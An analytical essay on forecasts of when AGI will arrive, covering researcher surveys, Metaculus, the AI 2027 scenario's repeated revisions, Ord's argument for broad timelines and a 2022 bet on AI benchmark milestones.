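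The large movements between rounds are also less informative than they look. From 2022 to 2023, the median moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds and seem to have changed researchers' general impression of AI much more than their expectations about particular tasks.

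The shape of the curves explains some of this. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the pooled chance for occupations reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. On a curve that flat, a few percentage points can move the median by decades, just as they could for Erdil.

### What pooling hides

Suppose five researchers give a milestone a 95% chance of being reached by some date and five others give it 5%. The average is 50%, but none of them thinks the chance is close to 50%. A reader who sees only the average can't distinguish this group from ten researchers who all say 50%.

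The answers about occupations look a lot like those of the divided group. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. The 2116 median is therefore roughly the year when the average probability across two opposed camps reaches 50%. Answers about tasks also varied widely, but they didn't form two such clear camps.

The survey's published graphs obscure how much the respondents disagreed. The shaded band around each pooled curve shows the uncertainty in the average, which is small with thousands of respondents. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. The respondents may not have known how much they disagreed. When asked how much their view of when AI would be able to do every task differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

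Averaging the years is a poor way to pool the answers, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among researchers who gave years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year, weighting the questions about tasks and occupations equally. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also reports that the chance by 2048 was below 1% in a quarter of the individual curves and above 60% in another quarter.

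Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is a better way to pool than the mean. He is more confident about combining the two questions, but that choice is also debatable. If researchers took the two questions to mean different things, 2073 is a compromise between their answers and isn't the answer to either.

He combines them because people can otherwise choose whichever headline result they like. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Someone reading these articles would learn that AI researchers expected human-level AI by 2047, but would probably not learn about the 2116 date for occupations.

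Adamczewski would prefer people not to quote a single year, and suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That is better than one date, although it still leaves out the disagreement. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the wording of the question rather than from differences between researchers. Their answers depend so much on which version they got that many of them may not have a settled view. He acknowledges in a footnote that some might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

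### The round from December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median forecast was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The median for tasks was 18 years away, compared with 45 years in 2016.

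The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team drew its list from. The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in AI.

In a much smaller survey in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, 22% thought that such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore between 2029 and 2031. This definition is much easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply", so we can't conclude that the typical researcher's timeline has shrunk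 by a decade. About half of the 103 also thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

### What the Metaculus median is a median of

Metaculus avoids the vagueness of "every task" by using tests. Its question about the first "general" AI system requires a single unified system to pass all of them. The hardest to fake is a two-hour Turing test, which the system must pass reliably while exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

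The November 2030 median given earlier, from about 1,900 forecasters in the second half of 2026, is the latest available. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median was April 2030 in early 2025 and June 2033 in late October 2025, so over about a year and a half it rose by about three years and then fell most of the way back. The set of forecasters also changed over that time, which may explain some of the movement.

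These criteria could make the median either too early or too late as a date for AGI. A system might pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs, which involve months of work and changing instructions. Traders in a tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable using the term "AGI" for the system that passed. Conversely, AI could do nearly all cognitive work and still fail the model car test. The question would then stay open until robotics caught up, and the median would be more a forecast of robotics than of AGI.

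### Who was too slow

Many nearer forecasts can already be scored, unlike those for 2042 or 2098. Some of the best come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose AGI forecasts appeared in the first section. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

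In the article that supplied the revenue figures for judging Erdil's forecast, Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the panel:

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
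| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on jobs and GDP | Most forecasters: small | Small |

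Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel, but his benchmark forecasts were still much too low. By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He says a forecaster who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

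The third row of the table is striking because the forecasts looked only eight months ahead. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI's longest "time horizon" at 80% success would be by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so each group expected the record to at least double by then. By Todd's dating, AI had already reached three hours in April.

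In the same survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, the experts by 2030, and the public by 2037. Superforecasters may have done worst over the 18 months, but by the end they expected faster progress than the experts did, at least on this measure.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, although it looks trivial.

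If a score's odds double at regular intervals, the score climbs from 2% to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and 40%, and reaches 94% after another four or five doublings. So when the best FrontierMath score was 40%, AI was a little over halfway from 2% to 94%, measured in doublings. Someone who thought in percentage points would have expected the remaining gains to take much longer.

The misses in the table are not independent. If forecasters doubted that the faster trend would last, that doubt alone would have made their forecasts too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. The table is therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than five separate errors would be. Todd also made one forecast that may turn out too high, a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

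The last row shouldn't count for much in anyone's favour, because people with short and long timelines made the same prediction. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. The row shows that AI can reach benchmark scores far earlier than forecast while its effects on jobs and GDP stay small.

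### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

One task in the researchers' survey was solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2023 the pooled median for this task was 27 years away, or about 2050, the most distant of the 39 tasks. In the December 2024 round, it was about 2054, according to Todd.

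On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd had written in October that AI seemed to have solved another of the seven in September, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years but waited less than two.

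Few others had predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. The expert panel had considered a looser version of the question, which also counted AI that could "substantially assist" in solving one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance by 2040 and the least optimistic quarter 30%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict in July 2025 that AI would solve one, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

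The same researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2042. Moving it 28 years earlier as well would give 2014, before the survey took place. Shortening the wait in proportion also fails. If AI solved a Millennium problem in about a fifteenth of the expected time, and every other task sped up as much, the 18 years to 2042 would shrink to 14 months, and machines would have outperformed people at everything by early 2026, which did not happen.

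The researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a Millennium problem. In 2024 their median for a Millennium problem was 12 years later than their median for every task. These two medians don't quite contradict each other, since machines could be better than any human mathematician at solving a Millennium problem and still need years to solve one. Mathematics seems to have suited AI particularly well. A computer can check a proof line by line, which gives an AI in training quick and reliable feedback, and proofs require no physical work. Todd attributes his own 7% to having expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

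If that is why the forecast failed, the failure is mainly evidence about tasks that resemble mathematics, where an AI can easily practise and check its answers. Much of a programmer's work is like this. The researchers' dates could still be about right for work that isn't, such as running a business or looking after a patient. Erdil gave much the same reason for not changing his mind more after AI reached gold standard at the mathematical olympiad.

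Still, because of the miss, we should give less weight to the 2042 and 2098 medians, especially as an argument against short timelines. Anyone who says AGI can't be close because most experts expect it decades from now is relying on a group that also expected this milestone to be decades away.

Weighting researchers by how well they forecast nearer events could work better than discounting the whole group, because some of them disagreed with the average. Suppose one researcher gave a Millennium problem a 20% chance of being solved by the end of 2026 and had an AGI median of 2032, while another gave it 1% and had a median of 2060. If they started with equal weight, the first should now have about 95% of the weight between them by Bayes' rule, because she considered the proof 20 times as probable. The pooled AGI median should then move most of the way towards hers. AI Impacts could try this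 with the real answers, since many respondents gave forecasts both for a few specific tasks and for AGI.

With only one event, though, this would mostly reward whoever gave the highest probability, including people who expected everything to happen by 2026. A fair version would have to score each researcher on many tasks, including ones AI still can't do. Someone who was right about the Millennium problem but also expected robot electricians by now would then lose some credit.

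## The AI 2027 forecasts: a most likely year read as a median

Changes in a forecaster's dates can be informative long before AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, publicly revised its dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026.

The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, and AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as the sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026, which later read like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years in between.

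### How the scenario got its date

When the group began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, as it had been since late 2022. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Co-author Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

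In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. Lifland's median in April was 2031. A co-author later explained that redating a nearly final draft would have been a lot of work, and that the group wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise. The others thought 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

A reader found this slightly disingenuous and thought 2029 or 2030 would have been better. The co-author saw nothing wrong with using the most likely year, as long as it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it.

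Another reader compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months but write a step-by-step plan that takes four. The other two months allow for delays they expect but can't specify in advance. A scenario is also a list of steps, so its date will tend to be earlier than its writer's median.

### What the newspapers compared

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that an expert had delayed his timeline for AI destroying humanity. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the mistakes in the coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Others compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the median from a new one, or treated one author's settings in the model as another author's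 forecast.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely. But it compares that year with the new model's forecasts of autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Those forecasts came from a website that used Lifland's settings by default, while the scenario's date had come from Kokotajlo.

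Lifland's own forecast also differed from the model's output. He thought full automation of coding would come later than the model predicted, and that progress after it would be faster. His median was about 1.5 years later than the model's for full automation of coding and about 1.5 years earlier for AGI.

The website had also set every input to its median, which doesn't generally produce the median date. Suppose AGI needs three independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of happening within five years. A model with all three inputs at their medians gives a date five years away, but the chance of having all three breakthroughs by then is one in eight.

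The size of the delay depends on which dates we compare:

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence: the scenario's date, then the website's | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

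The first row is based on the assumption that the scenario's year was also Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI. The row's new year comes from the distribution Ord plotted in March 2026.

The Independent put the delay at about three years, which is close to how far the medians moved, but readers who subtracted its two dates for superintelligence would have got seven years. The article also quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The trade publication Capacity explicitly treated the most likely year as a median when it called 2027 a "central estimate" in *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*.

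The group accepts that the comparison was tricky, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, had anticipated the problem. Its review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, predicts a backlash if 2027 passes quietly, and says it is unfortunate that the scenario gave its own warning about this only in places like a footnote.

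### What moved each forecast

The group's updates use more than one milestone. The Automated Coder is the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Direction |
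|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (compared with April 2025) | AGI | 2028 → December 2030 | 2031 → January 2035 | later |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 → mid-2028 | early 2032 → mid-2030 | earlier |
| April 2026 | AGI | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | earlier |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 → November 2027 | mid-2030 → January 2030 | slightly earlier |
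| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 → 2027 | about 2030 → 2027 | earlier |

Most of the change in the first row came before December. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, after the group had corrected mistakes in its original model and after evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and to 2030 in November, because events were happening more slowly than in the scenario.

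By April 2026, programming agents had improved faster than the group expected. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

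Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his shift in April came from the lower requirement, and the rest from faster progress.

The group's August forecasts reflected better methods more than new evidence. The group had been extrapolating time horizons, and it now also extrapolated coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers) and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he guessed the inputs to all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that its authors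 may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought, though they tried not to look at the results first.

The November update relied mainly on the METR report that had also alarmed Cotra. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

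Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

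The authors mostly concluded that their model had been wrong, and other evidence gave them some support. Anthropic had published figures on the share of its research and development that AI had automated, and extrapolating those put the Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027 without using METR's estimate. Extrapolating what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The evidence for a date around then is therefore better than the evidence for the 1.7.

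### August's percentiles and the pace of events

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their full distributions for the Automated Coder:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
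| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three medians span just over two years. The 10th percentiles are only five months apart, while the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. The forecasters nearly agree on how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, but disagree widely about how long it might take if the trend is disrupted. Someone preparing for an early arrival would therefore plan for much the same date whichever forecast they used.

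Most of the extra width accounts for unknowns. Lifland lengthens his forecast because the model may have undiscovered flaws and because AI might run short of training data. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group stated this assumption only in August. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Part of any difference between the August dates and older ones may therefore come from this assumption. A forecast that allowed for a deliberate slowdown would have later dates.

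The authors also compared real events with their scenario and found them moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. An event due 20 months after publication would take about 22 months at 90% and 29 at 70%. Kokotajlo's preferred figure was 75%, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he shifted his forecast one month earlier to account for this.

The range is wide because the result depends on which measures they include and how they average them. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next one, in which China starts to take AI seriously and merges its leading projects, had mostly not happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Their estimate of the pace rose from about 65% in April to 70–90% in August, but this doesn't necessarily mean that events sped up, because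 they dropped some older predictions in between.

If METR was right, by November AI's contribution to the speed of research had gone from behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. The world could still be behind on Chinese policy or public opinion, but research speed matters more because it drives the rest of what happens in the scenario.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord published his essay in March 2026, between the group's December and April updates. He thinks people should have broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees with it sees things less clearly. Many experts' own distributions are also broad. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

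*Broad timelines* uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show what a single year leaves out. The forecast implied a 28% chance of AGI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-thirds chance of being wrong. Ord also expects people to dismiss the whole field if a widely quoted year passes without incident, and thinks this will happen to some extent with 2027.

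He warns that a minister might misuse the uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or she might wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until it is too late for anything but the crudest measures.

Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years, such as founding a research field. His example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

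In the discussion of the essay, one reader gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within 2.5 years and 50% within five, but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. The reader argued that work aimed at short timelines does more good because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater and the near future is easier to plan for. The reader added that such work tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work that assumes a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Another reader thought preparation for early arrival was inadequate because so few people were trying to slow AI down.

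Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the two quantities in this dispute, the probability of each timeline and the good that a given effort would do in it. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, an hour spent on the short timelines is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good there as an hour spent on the long ones would do later. With the first reader's 50%, it only has to do more good. (The reader's figure is for a somewhat earlier milestone.)

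Ord's advice about the book also depends on his own distribution. Kokotajlo's was broad too, but with its median of December 2030, the book would have slightly less than half its value. Ord is right that planners should use a whole distribution, but they can't decide whether to start the book just by knowing that the distribution is broad.

One reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for applicants' test scores.

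### Planning by the median, and what it is good for

Suppose an engineer is building a safeguard that must be ready before the Automated Coder arrives. If she plans to finish on the median date, she has a 50% chance of being too late. To cut that chance to 10%, she would have to finish 10 months before the median on Kokotajlo's August forecast, two years before on Halstead's and 31 months before on Lifland's.

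The median is the best target only if finishing a month late costs the same as finishing a month early. If a month late costs *k* times as much, the best target is the date by which the chance of arrival is

1 / (*k* + 1)

Moving the target a month earlier avoids *k* units of harm if AI would otherwise have come first, and adds one unit if it wouldn't. At this date, the two balance on average. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, she should aim for the 10th percentile. For an irreversible catastrophe, *k* is much larger than nine, and the right date may already be too close to meet.

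Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with Lifland on the group's earlier forecasts, reasons this way in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026). Jurkovic puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, yet recommends work that could bring about a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months, before that date. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is also bad if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer.

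The median is still useful. It is short enough for a headline, a small chance of a very late date barely affects it, and forecasters have been stating it for years. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed its authors' past views, it used medians for AGI because it had more old records of those than of anything else. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both changed their minds by decades, which would be hard to see from a series of distributions.

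Medians are comparable over time only if the milestone and the assumptions stay the same, and even this record doesn't meet that condition. The group inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return".

### Bad forecasting or proper updating?

Forecasters should revise when there is news, so four revisions in a year aren't a fault in themselves. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, as Barnett suggested to Erdil, and Kokotajlo's record up to 2022 contains one. Since then his median has moved later and then earlier again, which looks more like a response to mixed evidence.

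A median can move later just because time passes, as Walt's did, so the probability of AGI by a fixed date is a fairer measure. For the end of 2027, Kokotajlo gave 50% in 2023 and less than 27% in early 2026, and he and his colleagues now give 35–65%. If he had ignored three years of evidence and stayed at 50%, his estimate would be about the same as it is now. The revisions haven't yet made him much more certain about that date, though that doesn't show they were mistakes.

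The reasons for the revisions matter more than their number. The April and November updates responded to new models and new measurements. Lifland's change in July 2025 came partly from errors in the group's own model, so it shows that the original forecast was worse than it looked. To his credit, he hadn't fully trusted the original model, so he had published 2030 as his own median for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. That milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder.

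Some of the smaller movements are probably noise. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared his medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after a closer look at his numbers and said his views weren't very stable on reflection. A shift of a few months, like Lifland's in August, could easily come from this kind of instability.

New evidence doesn't always narrow a forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that the group might become less certain if AGI started to look further away, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

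Mowshowitz thinks the November update went in the right direction but that much of it was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their research was going. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The authors now think it more likely than not that this milestone will arrive in 2027, which they didn't think about AGI when they published the scenario. If it doesn't arrive that year, that will count against them much more than it would have counted against the original scenario. But their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they are calling for one. Anyone who wants to test the forecast should agree now on how large a slowdown would invalidate the test.

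## A bet on benchmarks, made in 2022 and conceded in 2023

In 2025 Matthew Barnett was pressing Erdil to shorten his timelines. Three years earlier, Barnett had been betting against people who expected AGI soon.

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2022. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk.) Its author thought there was a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. The next day the post's author withdrew the call for an alarm but stood by the probability.

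### The milestones and the odds

Barnett and his fellow researcher Tamay Besiroglu chose seven milestones:

| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | More than 80% correct in every one of 57 subjects |
| High-school competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark) | More than 90% correct, without a calculator or running code |
| Competition-level programming problems (the APPS benchmark) | More than 80% solved with a single attempt at each, passing every test case |
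| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal |
| Computation used to train one model | 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion worth at cloud-computing prices |
| A robot that loads a dishwasher, unloads it and puts the dishes away | Errors in under 1% of runs, in less than 120% of the time a person takes |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

They bet that no more than one of the seven would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and the LessWrong user Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500. They wanted 3:1 odds in their favour for a deadline of 1 January 2030, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted, risking $1,500 to win $500.

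Several readers complained that these odds didn't contradict the post. Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet was worth taking only if you thought at least two milestones were more than 75% likely, and the post had given a much more extreme outcome only a little over 30%. Suppose a reader thinks the post's claim is 30% likely to be true, and that two milestones by 2030 are 98% likely if it is true and 60% likely if it is false. Her overall probability of two milestones is then 71%, so she should turn down the bet even though she agrees with the post.

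Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He also thought the even-odds bet for 2026 did challenge the post, which had predicted big, obvious changes within three years. He told those who wanted different bets that writing good concrete ones was "actually really damn hard", and invited them to try.

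Barnett had picked benchmarks because people who disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world could still agree that it would do well on benchmarks first. That made the bet acceptable to both sides, but it meant that even people with long timelines could expect the milestones to happen. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at 3:1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

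One reader later wondered why so few of the many LessWrong users with short timelines had accepted the bet, and whether they believed what they said. Barnett said this was because hardly anyone had noticed how weak some of the benchmarks were. The return was also poor. Helm-Burger stood to gain 33% over nearly eight years, and another reader pointed out that an index fund would probably pay more.

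### Two concessions

In June 2022, within three months of the bet, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored over 50% on MATH. The previous best score was 6.9%, and it had come from GPT-2, a small model that was already three years old. Barnett downloaded the benchmark and read the problems, which he hadn't done before betting, and found that many were routine exercises. He now put his chances of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points for the two bets.

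One of his opponents offered to replace MATH with a harder benchmark and bet again at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying that he had been too careless the first time and didn't want to do the research for a replacement.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and readers started telling Barnett he had lost or was about to. He pointed out that nobody had shown GPT-4 to be above 80% in every subject. The compute milestone concerned the cost of a single training run, so a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer wouldn't have met it, though another reader thought it might.

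Barnett conceded on 16 March anyway, and paid. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality. He also didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to give it back if the world turned out better than expected.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that prediction-market traders have a derogatory term for someone who makes a far-sighted bet but loses it on the small print. Barnett and Besiroglu spared their opponents that risk by paying early, which also ended the bet before anyone had to apply its rules.

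### Which milestones had happened by 2026

Before conceding, Barnett went back through the list and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost every item. His verdicts are in the middle column:

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | Met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Guessing alone scores 25%, and results were improving fast | Probably not in every subject |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems were routine | Yes, in September 2024 |
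| APPS | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests | Unclear |
| Olympiad gold | Possibly easier than he had been led to believe | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Training compute | The existing trend would meet it easily | Unclear |
| Dishwasher robot | Still a sound prediction | No |
| Tesla | Most people drive further than 100,000 miles in a lifetime | No |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model called o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, which met the bet's threshold. For the olympiad, the pair had borrowed their criteria from a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the researchers' forecasts from early 2022. Christiano gave about an 8% chance of gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Developers had to build the AI before the contest, so that it couldn't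 have trained on the questions.

On these results, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet about five months before the deadline, and more than two years after Barnett paid. They might have been able to dispute the loss on one ground, because their terms excluded any result from a model that had trained on the test questions. A reader linked to a paper suggesting that MATH problems had leaked into training data. In that paper, models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Another reader objected that changing the numbers can also make a problem harder.

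MMLU shows how errors in a benchmark can make a clear numerical threshold badly misleading. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 questions from each subject by hand. They found errors in 57 of the virology questions, and the official answer was wrong for about a third of the 100. A virologist who answered every question correctly would therefore score no more than about 67%. The best models of the time scored about 60% on the full set of virology questions and around 90% on those without errors.

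To score more than 80% in virology, a model would have to reproduce many of the test's wrong answers. It would most likely do that by memorising the test, which the bet's terms counted as cheating. So the milestone that many readers thought GPT-4 had met was probably impossible to meet without cheating.

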